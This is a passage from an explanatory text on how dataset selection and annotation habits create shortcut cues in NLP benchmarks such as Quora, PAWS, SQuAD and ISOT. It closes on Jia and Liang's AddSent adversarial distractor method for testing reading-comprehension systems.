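Only the ratio of inclusion chances can change with $c$. It is 16 for popular pairs ($0.8/0.05$) and 1 for the others, which is why popularity became a cue. If the researcher had taken 80% of all duplicates and 20% of all non-duplicates, the ratio would have been 4 everywhere, and the dataset would have been balanced without a cue. Taking popular pairs half as often as others, whatever their label, would not have changed the ratio. Oversampling a rare label therefore creates a cue only when that label is favored more strongly for some values of a feature than for others.

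Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox. For example, if people become celebrities through talent or good looks, the two can be negatively correlated among celebrities even if they are unrelated in the general population.

### Predicting duplicates without reading the questions

The choice of examples also seems to have created a cue in Quora's question pairs. According to Quora's account of the dataset, which Zhang and colleagues quote, the first round of sampling returned far more duplicates than non-duplicates. The company then added non-duplicates, some of them pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the added questions appear in few pairs, which would explain why the number of times a question appears predicts the label. They did not have enough detail about the sampling to confirm this.

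They measured how well such counts predict the labels by training a classifier on three numbers and no text: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second does, and how many other questions are paired with both.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on Quora pairs |
|---|---|
| None (always the same answer) | 50.00% |
| 15 measures of length and word overlap | 68.20% |
| The three counts | 79.63% |
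| Both questions, read by a neural network | 82.58% |

The number of shared partners alone was enough to reach 79.66% accuracy. The same method worked less well on other datasets. On SNLI it reached 36.6%, about three points above the majority baseline, because repeated hypotheses are more often entailments. Vague, true sentences are probably the easiest for workers to reuse. On MNLI the counts did not help.

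A model that reads one pair at a time has no access to these counts. To test whether it could still exploit them, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on the text of the Quora pairs and then paired each of the 517,970 distinct training questions with itself. Every such pair is a duplicate, yet the network classified about one in ten as non-duplicates, and it tended to give lower scores to questions that occur only once in the dataset. Because the network was trained on these questions, it may have learned which ones, or which topics, usually come with the label "not duplicate".

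Zhang and colleagues also tried to undo the selection by giving each pair a weight equal to one divided by its estimated chance of inclusion. In the example above, the 200 popular non-duplicates would each get a weight of $1/0.05=20$ and so stand for the original 4,000. On the weighted test set, the three counts predicted the label only 54.40% of the time, close to the majority baseline of 51.62%. The network trained with weights did slightly worse on the ordinary test but better on the others:

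| Test | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Quora test set, unweighted | 83.97% | 82.90% |
| Quora test set, weighted | 78.76% | 80.11% |
| Questions paired with themselves | 89.46% | 92.62% |
| MSRP (paraphrases from news) | 51.94% | 56.77% |
| SICK, recast as a similarity task | 64.95% | 66.05% |

The gains on MSRP and SICK suggest that the cue had been hurting the networks' performance, although both networks did worse on MSRP than a model that always gives the most common answer would. The weights also depend on the counts being unrelated to the label in the real world, which the data cannot confirm. Popular questions may attract more rewordings, in which case part of the association is genuine. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how far their assumptions hold for Quora.

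### Same words, different meaning

Word overlap is a less artificial cue, since questions with the same words usually do mean the same thing. But a dataset may contain too few exceptions for a model to learn from. The non-duplicates in Quora's dataset come mainly from related questions, which tend to differ in wording. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that only about 1,000 of the 400,000 pairs consist of the same words in a different order, and that 20% of those are not paraphrases. A model that ignores word order could get all of these roughly 200 non-paraphrases wrong and lose almost no accuracy, since they make up only 0.05% of the dataset.

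PAWS supplies the missing cases. A program took real sentences, swapped words or phrases of the same category, such as two adjectives or two place names, and kept the results that a language model rated as natural. For example, it turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" People then corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five others judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. The final dataset includes only pairs on which at least four of the five agreed.

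BERT, trained on Quora pairs, reached 90.5% accuracy on Quora's own test set and 33.5% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only 31.3% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model would score about 31% by calling every pair a paraphrase and about 69% by calling none of them a paraphrase. The area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure because it depends on how a model ranks the pairs, not on the threshold it uses to classify them. BERT scored 35.1% on this measure, while random ranking would score about 31%. Its confidence was therefore almost useless for telling paraphrases from non-paraphrases when the words were the same.

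Zhang, Baldridge and He then added 11,988 PAWS pairs to the training data. BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose to 85.0% and stayed at 90.5% on Quora. A simpler model that ignores word order, except within pairs of adjacent words, improved only from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS. BERT could evidently learn to use word order, but classifying the Quora pairs had required little use of it.

Since the added pairs came from the same program as the test pairs, some of the improvement could reflect quirks of that program. Results from DIIN, one of the models from the SNLI experiments, suggest this is only part of the explanation. On PAWS pairs made from Wikipedia sentences, its area under the curve was 46.0% after training on Quora alone, about what random ranking would give. Adding PAWS pairs from Quora to the training data raised it to 70.5%, and adding PAWS pairs from Wikipedia instead raised it to 92.9%.

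### What SQuAD's collection rules favor

The cues in SQuAD 1.1, the release before SQuAD 2.0 added unanswerable questions, came from both writing habits and selection. Each worker saw a Wikipedia paragraph, had about four minutes to write up to five questions on it, and highlighted the smallest segment that answered each question. The conditions relevant to these cues are that workers could see the passage as they wrote, every question had an answer in it, and the answers were short spans.

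Writing questions with the passage in view favors context matching, or choosing a span because words from the question appear near it. Rajpurkar and colleagues anticipated the problem. They told workers to use their own words, repeated the reminder above each paragraph and disabled copying and pasting. Many questions still follow the passage closely. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a geology passage, which explains that finding "the key bed" may help determine whether a fault is "a normal fault or a thrust fault". The question repeats the phrase about the two kinds of fault and asks what helps to tell them apart.

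In *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) compared SQuAD with their own dataset of questions about CNN articles, whose question writers saw only the articles' headlines and summary points. They hand-labeled 1,000 questions from each dataset by the hardest step needed to answer them. Word matching was enough for 39.8% of SQuAD questions and 32.7% of NewsQA questions. The difference is surprisingly small, perhaps because SQuAD's instructions encouraged rewording. Recognizing a paraphrase was required for 34.3% of SQuAD questions and 27.0% of NewsQA questions.

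A second comparison shows a much larger gap. Trischler and colleagues picked the sentence that shared the most words with the question, giving more weight to words that occur in few sentences. This sentence contained the answer 79.4% of the time on SQuAD, but only 35.4% of the time on NewsQA. Length explains little of the difference, even though news articles are longer and so offer more wrong sentences. When the researchers joined neighboring SQuAD passages into texts averaging 40 sentences, the method still found the right sentence 71.0% of the time. The two datasets also differ in subject and in how their makers screened questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of letting question writers see the passage.

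Counting shared words located the answer's sentence about as often as Rajpurkar and colleagues' trained model, which did so 79.3% of the time. That model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with 180 million features. But the task also requires choosing the answer itself, and a baseline that did this mainly by word overlap got an F1 of about 20%, compared with 51.0% for the trained model.

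The second condition, that every question has an answer in the passage, is selection in the strict sense because it excludes questions the passage doesn't answer. A model trained on SQuAD 1.1 only has to rank candidate answers, without judging whether the evidence for any of them is sufficient. Weak evidence is enough if the evidence for the other candidates is weaker. For example, if a passage contains only one date, a "when" question about it has one plausible answer. In NewsQA, by contrast, annotators agreed that 9.5% of the questions had no answer in the article.

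Short answers favor type matching, which means choosing a span because it is the kind of thing the question asks for. Dates, other numbers and proper names make up 52.4% of SQuAD's answers, and a program can often recognize them without understanding the sentence. Rajpurkar and colleagues' model had an F1 of 72.1% on dates but only 31.2% on verb phrases, while people scored 93.9% and 82.4%. The researchers attribute the model's success with dates and numbers to the small number of plausible candidates and to most such answers being a single word.

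### Answers in the first sentence

Answers in SQuAD are also unevenly positioned. Of the 87,599 training questions, 28,263 have their answer in the first sentence of the passage. To test the effect of selection, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained models only on these questions and tested them on the whole development set, where answers can be anywhere in the passage. As a control, they trained the same models on a random sample of the same size.

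They used BERT; BiDAF, an older question-answering network; and XLNet, a pretrained model that encodes the distances between words instead of their absolute positions. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Random sample, all questions | First-sentence training, all questions | First-sentence training, answer in first sentence | First-sentence training, answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.52 | 27.92 | 72.91 | 4.34 |
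| BERT | 85.06 | 37.48 | 85.81 | 12.12 |
| XLNet | 88.32 | 45.27 | 87.24 | 16.77 |

BERT scored 85.81 on a test set selected in the same way as the training set, so testing on that set alone would not have revealed a problem. The models predict the positions of an answer's first and last words, which makes position an easy cue to learn.

Two variations show that the questions themselves were adequate for teaching the task. When Ko and colleagues cut each training passage to its first sentence, removing the sentences that never held the answer, BERT's F1 on the full development set recovered to 81.18. When they instead shuffled the sentences in each training passage, F1 rose to 81.90. A training method that discounts whatever the answer's position alone predicts also brought F1 back to 81.64.

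The effect was weaker for other positions. BERT's F1 was 43.14 after training only on answers in the second sentence and 66.69 after training only on answers in the fifth sentence or later, even though these training sets were smaller. Ko and colleagues suggest that later sentences begin at more varied points in the passage, which makes the cue less precise. On NewsQA, training on first-sentence answers gave an F1 of 27.99, compared with 56.15 for the same number of answers from later sentences.

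The experiment shows that an extreme selection of examples can create position bias, not that the full SQuAD dataset does, although Ho and colleagues cite it as demonstrating position bias in SQuAD. BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored 88.68 on answers in the first sentence and 88.61 on the rest. The full training set has enough answers in other sentences to keep the model from relying on the first.

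### When the source stands in for the truth

ISOT, a widely used collection of real and fake news, contains 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. This selection excluded false Reuters stories and true stories from the flagged outlets, so the source completely determines the label. A rule that detects the source therefore gets the same score as one that detects falsehood. Giving some examples more weight can't fix this, because the collection contains none of the excluded kinds.

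Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, investigated how classifiers reach near-perfect scores on this collection. F1 has the same formula here as for SQuAD, but $P$ is the share of articles labeled fake that are fake, and $R$ is the share of fake articles that the classifier labels fake. A classifier given only each article's subject category had an F1 of 1.000, because real and fake articles use different category names. The text also reveals the source, since "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.

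Removing the obvious cues made little difference. A simple word-based classifier had an F1 of 0.9935 on the raw text and 0.9814 after Verma deleted the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles. Deleting the 1,000 most predictive remaining words lowered this to 0.9263. These words reflect house style. "Said" and the names of weekdays pointed to Reuters, while "video" and "getty", from photo credits, pointed to the fake outlets. The text contains so many weak traces of its source that filtering out words cannot make the collection a test of truthfulness.

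Verma next trained classifiers on some subject categories and tested them on others, adjusting the test results to the original proportion of fake articles to keep the comparison fair. The best word-based classifier's score fell from 0.9905 on the ordinary test to 0.9427 on new categories, while the score of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fell from 0.9993 to 0.6886. DistilBERT still ranked fake articles above real ones fairly well, so much of its drop came from labeling almost everything fake. The usual check during development would have missed this problem, because DistilBERT's F1 on held-out articles from the training categories was 0.9995. Splitting the articles by date did not reveal it either, because each outlet's style changed little over the period.

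Verma also tested the classifiers on 1,267 political statements from the test set of LIAR, a separate collection rated by fact-checkers. Every classifier did worse than always answering "real", which is right 56.35% of the time. The classifiers gave a random false statement a higher "fake" score than a random true one only 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Verma acknowledges that part of this failure may come from the change in the kind of text, since these statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles 415. The perfect score from subject categories is more direct evidence of a shortcut, since a classifier can get it without using any of the claims in the articles.

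## Answering SQuAD questions by matching the expected answer type

SQuAD's collection rules favor type matching and context matching. Type matching picks a span of the expected answer type, such as a date for "when" or a person for "who". Context matching picks a span near words from the question. Question-answering programs of the late 1990s already contained handwritten versions of both. In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) built neural networks around these two methods to find out how well the methods work on SQuAD.

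### The dates of St. Kazimierz Church

Their opening example is the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage is about Warsaw. One sentence reports that building activity occurred in numerous palaces and churches, and the next lists examples: "Krasinski Palace (1677-1683), Wilanow Palace (1677-1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692)". To understand why the last pair of years is the answer, a reader has to connect the two sentences, since only the first mentions building activity and only the second mentions this church. Type and context matching get there without making the connection. These are some of the spans a system could choose:

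| Candidate span | A time? | Question words nearby |
|---|---|---|
| numerous noble palaces | No | "building activity occurred" just before |
| the later decades of the 17th century | Yes | "churches" just before, "building activity occurred" further back |
| Krasinski Palace | No | None |
| 1677–1683 | Yes | None |
| Wilanow Palace | No | "St. Kazimierz Church" a few words later |
| 1677–1696 | Yes | "St. Kazimierz Church" just after |
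| 1688–1692 | Yes | "St. Kazimierz Church" directly before |

"When" means the answer should be a time, which leaves four candidates. Only 1688–1692 directly follows the name of the church, so choosing the candidate nearest to the question's words gives that answer.

The rule works only if it measures nearness sensibly. The church's name also comes right after 1677–1696, so counting the question words within five words on either side would not separate the last two dates. The phrase about the 17th century, which Weissenborn and colleagues left out when they shortened the passage, has even more of the question's words before it, but they are less distinctive than "Kazimierz". A good rule must therefore give more weight to rare words and account for which side of the date they appear on. A model can learn to do both from examples.

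### A model with little else to go on

Weissenborn and colleagues' simpler network is a bag-of-words model, which means that it largely ignores word order. It chooses an answer in five steps.

1. It lists every run of up to ten words as a candidate. A passage of $L$ words has $10L-45$ of them, or 1,455 for a typical SQuAD passage of 150 words. About 5% of SQuAD's answers are out of reach because they are too long.

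2. It extracts the expected type from the question. This is the question word or words, such as "who" or "how many". For "what" and "which" it is the noun phrase that follows, such as "year" in "what year did".

3. It gives each candidate a type score. The model represents words as embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. It describes the type phrase by the embeddings of its first and last words and the average over all its words. It describes the candidate in the same way and adds the averages of the five words on each side, because a neighbor like "president" helps to identify a person. A small neural network turns the two descriptions into a score, $g_{\text{type}}$. Nobody tells it that "when" goes with years; it learns this from the training answers.

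4. It gives each candidate a context score. Every passage word gets a 1 if it also occurs in the question and a 0 if not, with very common words excluded. It also gets a weighted value that allows for related words and favors rare ones. If only identical words counted, this value would be the number of times the word occurs in the question divided by the number of times it occurs in the passage. A question word found once in the passage would then count as 1, and one found five times as 0.2 each time. The model averages both values over the 5, 10 and 20 words to the left and to the right, which makes $2\times 3\times 2=12$ numbers. The context score, $g_{\text{ctxt}}$, is their sum after each is multiplied by a learned weight.

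5. It adds the two scores and picks the candidate with the highest total.

During training, the total for the span from word $s$ to word $e$ determines its probability:

$$P(s,e)=\frac{\exp\big(g_{\text{type}}(s,e)+g_{\text{ctxt}}(s,e)\big)}{\sum_{s',e'}\exp\big(g_{\text{type}}(s',e')+g_{\text{ctxt}}(s',e')\big)}.$$

For two candidates $a$ and $b$, this gives

$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=\big[g_{\text{type}}(a)-g_{\text{type}}(b)\big]+\big[g_{\text{ctxt}}(a)-g_{\text{ctxt}}(b)\big].$$

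When both are dates and the question begins with "when", the first bracket is close to zero and the context decides.

The rest of the question affects the result only through word matches. "Who defeated the Saxons?" and "Who did the Saxons defeat?" give the model almost the same input, although they have different answers.

The bag-of-words model had an F1 of 56.2 on SQuAD's development set and answered 43.8% of the questions exactly right. Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression had an F1 of 51.0 and answered 40.0% exactly right. On NewsQA, the bag-of-words model's F1 was only 37.6, which fits the earlier finding that shared words are a much poorer guide to the answer in that dataset.

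### FastQA and its more complex rivals

The second network, FastQA, can use word order because it runs a recurrent network over the passage in both directions. A recurrent network processes text word by word and carries information along as it goes. Most competing systems also had an interaction layer that compared each word of the passage with each word of the question, but FastQA does not. Its recurrent network receives only the passage and the two word-match values from the bag-of-words model. FastQA uses a summary of the question at the end, when it selects the answer.

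| System | Questions | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words model | Development | 56.2 | 43.8 |
| Recurrent network without word-match values | Development | 58.2 | 48.7 |
| The same, with the 0-or-1 value | Development | 71.8 | 62.3 |
| The same, with both values | Development | 74.9 | 65.5 |
| FastQA, complete | Development | 76.3 | 67.8 |
| FastQA, complete | Test | 77.1 | 68.4 |
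| BiDAF | Test | 77.3 | 68.0 |
| FastQA with an interaction layer | Test | 78.9 | 70.8 |

Marking which passage words occur in the question raised F1 by 13.6 points, more than all the later refinements combined. Weissenborn and colleagues explain that this information lets a network focus on the relevant part of the passage instead of processing the passage for every possible question.

FastQA came within 0.2 points of BiDAF, a far more complex system built around its interaction layer. Adding such a layer to FastQA raised its test score by 1.8 points, but made it about half as fast and at least doubled its memory use. On the development set, the extended version got 589 questions right that plain FastQA got wrong, and the reverse happened for 415. The researchers found no systematic difference between the two groups of questions in length, question type or the reasoning required.

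The bag-of-words model can use little except type and context, so its score of 56.2 is a fair estimate of what a basic version of the two rules can achieve. FastQA's 77.1 shows that a high score did not require an interaction layer. It does not show that FastQA only matches type and context, since the model could have learned something better from word order. The gap of about 20 points does not measure real comprehension either. Recurrent networks are good at recognizing names and finding where phrases begin and end, so part of the gap may just come from better type matching.

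### A hand check of 105 answers

Weissenborn and colleagues examined some of FastQA's answers to development questions. They judged that the combined heuristic covered about 44 of 50 correct answers (88%) and that simply applying it explained about 35 of 55 errors (64%). They concluded that FastQA mostly learns this heuristic and that other models with similar scores probably do too.

When asked "On what date was the record low temperature in Fresno?", FastQA answered July 8, 1905, which the passage gives as the date of the city's record high. The passage gives January 6, 1913 for the record low. Both are dates with words from the question shortly before them, "temperature" and "Fresno" for the first and "record" and "low" for the second. The sentence structure shows which date belongs to which record, but FastQA apparently did not use it.

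The samples are small. If they were random, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 76% to 94% for the correct answers and about 50% to 75% for the errors. The heuristic would be important even at the lower ends of these intervals, so sample size is not the main weakness.

A bigger problem is that the correct answers are weak evidence of how FastQA found them. In the St. Kazimierz example, understanding the passage and matching type and context lead to the same answer. The 88% therefore shows mainly that the heuristic is enough for most of the questions FastQA gets right. The errors are better evidence, because there the heuristic and careful reading lead to different answers. But deciding whether the heuristic "explains" an error takes judgment, particularly since it does not specify how near a word must be. Weissenborn and colleagues do not report using a second judge or measuring how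 often the heuristic would seem to explain a randomly chosen wrong span.

The check makes it likely that FastQA often followed the heuristic, but it can't establish how often. Extending this conclusion to other models is a guess based on their scores, and models with equal scores can follow different rules.

### Asking only the beginning of the question

A more direct test is to remove most of the question. If a model relies on the expected type, the first few words should often be enough. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, tried this with BiDAF, which they had trained on complete questions:

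| Part of the question given | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 14.9 | 7.0 |
| First two words | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| First four words | 44.6 | 30.7 |
| Whole question | 77.2 | 67.9 |

In one example, the passage describes how hackers targeted Sony Pictures in November 2014, and the question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" Given only the word "When", BiDAF still answered "November 2014", the only date in the passage.

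BiDAF kept 58% of its score when given only the first four words of each question, about a third of the 11.8-word average in SQuAD. However, those four words often include more than the question's type. "When did hackers get" contains a word that also occurs beside the answer, so BiDAF could have used context matching as well. The one-word score is a purer test of type matching, but only for questions that open with an informative word like "when", since "what" needs the next noun to indicate a type. BiDAF was also not trained on such fragments, and a model that was might do better.

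Type matching was easier to see in QAngaroo, another dataset that Sugawara and colleagues tested. Its questions are database entries with a blank, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England". BiDAF had an F1 of 49.3 when given the whole entry and 47.5 when given only the relation, such as "country_of_citizenship", so it hardly used the name of the person or thing the question was about.

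### The questions that both rules miss

Sugawara and colleagues then separated out the SQuAD questions that neither rule seemed to solve. They called a question hard if BiDAF scored zero on it from the first two words and if the answer was not in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. This left 15.7% of the development questions, on which BiDAF, now given the whole question, had an F1 of 45.2. Its overall score of 77.2 implies an average of about 83 on the rest:

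$$\frac{77.2-0.157\times 45.2}{0.843}\approx 83.2.$$

As with the hard items in SNLI, the split partly guarantees this gap, because one of its two conditions is that BiDAF failed with a shortened question. To find out what else distinguished the groups, Sugawara and colleagues labeled 30 questions from each by hand, without knowing which group a question came from. Among the questions with a clear answer and more than one candidate, matching words was enough for 59.1% of the easy ones and 21.7% of the hard ones. Background knowledge was necessary for 22.7% of the easy ones and 47.8% of the hard ones. The hard questions do seem to require more understanding, though more of them were also ambiguous (13.3%, compared with 3.3%).

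*Auditing Failure Attribution* points out that a model's score on the questions a heuristic can't answer shows only what the model gains over the heuristic, and leaves out the questions that the heuristic gets right and the model gets wrong. Sugawara and colleagues also advise against using the hard questions as a new test set, because filtering may create new cues.

In the hand-labeled samples, only 7 of 30 easy questions (23.3%) and 3 of 30 hard ones (10.0%) had a single plausible candidate, like the date in the Sony passage. Weighted by the size of the two groups, that is about 21% of SQuAD. The samples are small, but they suggest that type alone rarely determines the answer, and that the remaining questions require context matching or something better.

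### Removing the question or the passage

Two other tests seem at first to show that SQuAD does not have this problem. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) tested QANet, one of the best SQuAD systems of the time, on corrupted versions of the data. The passage-only version paired each passage with a randomly assigned question. The question-only version kept each question but replaced its passage with random words, with the answers to all the relevant questions scattered among them.

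| Input to QANet | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Question and passage | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| Passage only | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Question only | 4.0 | 0.6 |

Kaushik and Lipton conclude that SQuAD is "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging" task. This is reasonable compared with the other datasets they tested. On some tasks in bAbI, a collection of artificial stories, a model without the question did as well as one that had it. But the low scores of question-only and passage-only models on SQuAD don't rule out type and context matching, because both rules need the question and the passage together. For example, a model can't match a "when" question to the only date in a passage unless it sees both. Feng and colleagues demonstrated for NLI that partial-input baselines can miss shortcuts of this kind.

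The question-only version kept the real answers among the random words, so QANet could in principle have matched types, for example by finding a name to answer a "who" question. Its F1 of 4.0 suggests that it could not, and is about what Rajpurkar and colleagues got by choosing phrases at random from the real passages (4.1). However, the random filler removed the neighboring words that help a network recognize a type, and it may have contained other names and numbers.

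The passage-only score is almost the same as the 14.9 that Sugawara and colleagues report for BiDAF when it is given only the first word of the question. The comparison is rough because the two models and their training differ, but it means that the 14.9 can't simply be credited to type matching. Some of it may come from a tendency to choose the sort of phrase that question writers like to ask about.

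### Shortened and altered questions for BERT

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, repeated the test with BERT on five datasets. These included SQuAD 2.0, which has unanswerable questions, and Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. They also tried two rules that don't use a trained question-answering model. One picks the first person named in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organization, event or work of art for "what". The other picks the first person named for every question.

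| System and input | F1, SQuAD 2.0 | F1, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, whole question | 75.6 | 73.5 |
| BERT, first half | 36.4 | 61.4 |
| BERT, first word | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| BERT, no question | 49.5 | 32.7 |
| First entity of the expected type | 30.0 | 35.9 |
| First person | 26.7 | 24.1 |

On Natural Questions, BERT's score rose from 32.7 with no question to 50.3 with only the first word, which is good evidence that it uses question words to select an answer. On SQuAD 2.0, however, BERT scored higher with no question than with half of one. Sen and Saffari attribute this mainly to the unanswerable questions. About half of the questions in this test have no answer, so a system that always declined to answer would score about 50, close to BERT's 49.5 with no question.

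The same feature probably inflates the scores of the two simple rules. Only 12.9% of the answers in the original SQuAD are people, yet always choosing the first person mentioned scored 26.7. If a passage mentions nobody, this rule presumably returns nothing, which counts as correct when the question has no answer. The score of 30.0 for choosing the first entity of the expected type therefore probably also overstates how well type matching works.

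Sen and Saffari also changed the inputs without shortening them. Shuffling the sentences of the passage lowered BERT's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 only from 75.6 to 70.5, so most of its answers evidently didn't depend on sentence order. One would expect this from a model that finds a promising sentence and picks a phrase from it, but many questions concern a single sentence, and a careful reader could answer those from a shuffled passage too. Adding "really", "definitely" or "actually" to the question left its meaning intact but lowered F1 slightly more, to 69.5.

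"Who wasn't the Norse leader?" has the same expected answer type and important words as "Who was the Norse leader?", so a system that matches type and context should give the same answer to both. Most of the models did roughly that with negated questions. On Natural Questions, BERT's answers to the negated questions still had an F1 of 68.9 when compared with the original answers. On SQuAD 2.0 the F1 was only 2.0, but this may reflect an annotation artifact rather than an understanding of negation. In the SQuAD 2.0 training set, 85% of questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" are unanswerable, so BERT could have learned to decline whenever it encountered these words.

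### Training on one kind of question

Lyu, Foster and Graham (2022), in *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain*, sorted SQuAD's questions into five classes: people, places, numbers (including dates), other entities, and descriptions. They trained BERT on increasing numbers of questions from a single class, from 500 to 8,000, and tested it on all five. BERT learned to answer each class mainly from examples of that class, especially for people and numbers. For instance, training on more number questions only slightly improved its performance on the other classes.

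The result suggests that much of what BERT learned was specific to the type of answer. If it had mostly learned to find the relevant part of a passage, practice on "how many" questions should have helped it with "who" questions. BERT did not necessarily learn to link question words to answer types, however. A model that sees only numbers as correct answers may simply learn to choose numbers, much as models trained on first-sentence answers learned to choose answers from the first sentence.

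### Guessing among candidates of the same type

How well type matching can work depends on how many candidates of the right type there are. If $m$ spans have the expected type, one of them is correct, and a system has no other information, a guess succeeds with probability $1/m$. Over $n$ questions with $m_1,\dots,m_n$ candidates, the expected share of correct answers is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m_i}.$$

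Guessing among candidates of the expected type is usually more accurate than the average number of candidates suggests. Suppose half of the questions have one candidate and half have four. The average of 2.5 candidates suggests an accuracy of $1/2.5=40\%$, but guessing gets $(1+0.25)/2=62.5\%$ right because the questions with a single candidate raise the score. A system that never compares candidates can therefore score well even on a dataset with many candidates per question on average.

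Breck, Light and colleagues (2001), in *Looking Under the Hood*, did this calculation for two older collections: 165 questions from TREC-9, a competition on searching news reports, and 186 about Canadian news stories for children. They imagined a system that always knows the expected type, always has a sentence containing the answer, and recognizes every phrase of that type in the sentence. The system then picks one of those phrases at random.

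| Expected type | TREC-9 | Children's news |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 78% | 75% |
| Person's name | 72% | 83% |
| Location | 70% | 68% |
| Agent (most "who" questions) | 63% | 40% |
| Quantity | 58% | 77% |
| Any other noun phrase | 33% | 25% |
| All types | 59% | 61% |

Even with all this help, the system would get about 40% of the questions wrong. For example, one sentence says that Nostradamus "lived from 1503 to 1566", and the question asks when he was born. A system that guesses between the two years is right half the time. To do better, it has to know that the first year is the year of his birth. Another question asks which city Massachusetts General Hospital is in, and the sentence lists several institutions in different cities. A more precise answer type doesn't help here, because the other candidates are also cities.

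These figures are for single sentences. A whole passage usually contains more candidates, so type matching needs context matching to narrow the search. Breck and colleagues found that context matching also has limits. For the question "How much was Babe Belanger paid to play amateur basketball?", one sentence says that "Babe Belanger never made a cent for her skills" and another that she played with a team called the Grads from 1929 to 1937. The only words either sentence shares with the question are "Babe Belanger", so no weighting of shared words can rank one above the other. For 21% of the questions about the children's stories, every correct sentence would rank below a wrong one under any such weighting.

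The two rules can make up for each other's weaknesses. The answer to a "how much" question should be an amount, so type favors the sentence with the cent over the one with the years. In the St. Kazimierz passage, four candidates had the right type, and context separated them. The combination fails when a wrong span has the right type and is also near the question's words, like the record high in Fresno.

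### When using the type becomes a shortcut

A model should consider the expected answer type, because an answer of the wrong type is usually incorrect. For example, an answer to a "when" question that isn't a time is almost always wrong. People also use the expected type when they skim a page for a year. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) describes a tool that extracts short answers from text by working out the expected type from the question and keeping only phrases that fit it.

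The condition is very informative. Suppose that 3 of the 1,455 spans in a typical passage have the expected type, and that the correct answer is one of them. Before considering type, each span has a chance of $1/1455$, or about 0.07%. Afterwards, each of the three has a chance of one in three. In symbols, with $A$ for "this span is the answer" and $T$ for "this span has the expected type",

$$P(A\mid T)=\frac{P(T\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(T)}=\frac{1\cdot\frac{1}{1455}}{\frac{3}{1455}}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

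Matching the expected type makes a span almost 500 times more likely to be the answer, but the span is still more likely wrong than right. Because $P(T\mid A)=1$, a type match is necessary for a correct answer, but it would be sufficient only if $P(A\mid T)=1$. The shortcut is to treat it as sufficient.

A correct answer must have the type implied by the whole question, and the question word is only a rough guide to that type. *Can Edge Probing Tasks Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (2021) implements the heuristic as a program that selects the sentence most similar to the question and then an entity of the expected type. If the program maps "who" to a person, it fails on "Who won the World Cup in 2002?", because the answer is a country. Some SQuAD answers also have the right type without being names or dates. For example, water droplets collide with ice crystals "within a cloud",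 which is a place, but a program that recognizes place names would not find it.

Correct answers often appear near words from the question, but so do other spans, so matching both context and answer type is still not enough to identify the answer. If the Warsaw passage had read "St. Kazimierz Church (restored 1688–1692)", the years would have had the same type and the same words from the question nearby, but they would no longer have been the dates of construction. A system that relied only on type and nearby words would still give those years as the answer, while a reader who understood the passage would notice the difference.

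A system that only matches the expected answer type is seldom penalized for it in SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer in the passage. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) gives a strict definition of when type matching alone is enough, limited to answers that are named entities. The passage must have only one entity of the answer's type. If it has two or more, the question is an anti-shortcut example, meaning that the shortcut gives the wrong answer or no unique answer.

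This definition can be used to sort questions without running a model, but it doesn't show which rule a model follows on the questions that type matching can solve, because comprehension gives the same answers there. Separating the two requires either a wrong span with the right type and the right neighboring words, or a question that the passage doesn't answer. Jia and Liang created such spans by adding a sentence to each passage, and SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions.

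## Adding wrong answers of the right type

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested whether sixteen published SQuAD systems had learned much more than type and context matching. They wrote a program that adds same-type distractors (wrong spans of the expected answer type) to the passages.

### How AddSent builds a distractor

The program, AddSent, puts one new sentence at the end of the passage. The question and its correct answer stay the same. AddSent works in four steps:

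1. It alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones.
2. It picks a fake answer. The program sorts the correct answer into one of 26 types and takes the fake answer that Jia and Liang had chosen for that type, such as "Jeff Dean" for a person.
3. It joins the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules.
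4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's grammar. Three others then reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent tries every approved version on the system under test and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. One question went through the steps as follows:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original question | What ABC division handles domestic television distribution? |
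| Altered question | What NBC division handles foreign television distribution? |
| Fake answer | Central Park |
| Added sentence | The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. |
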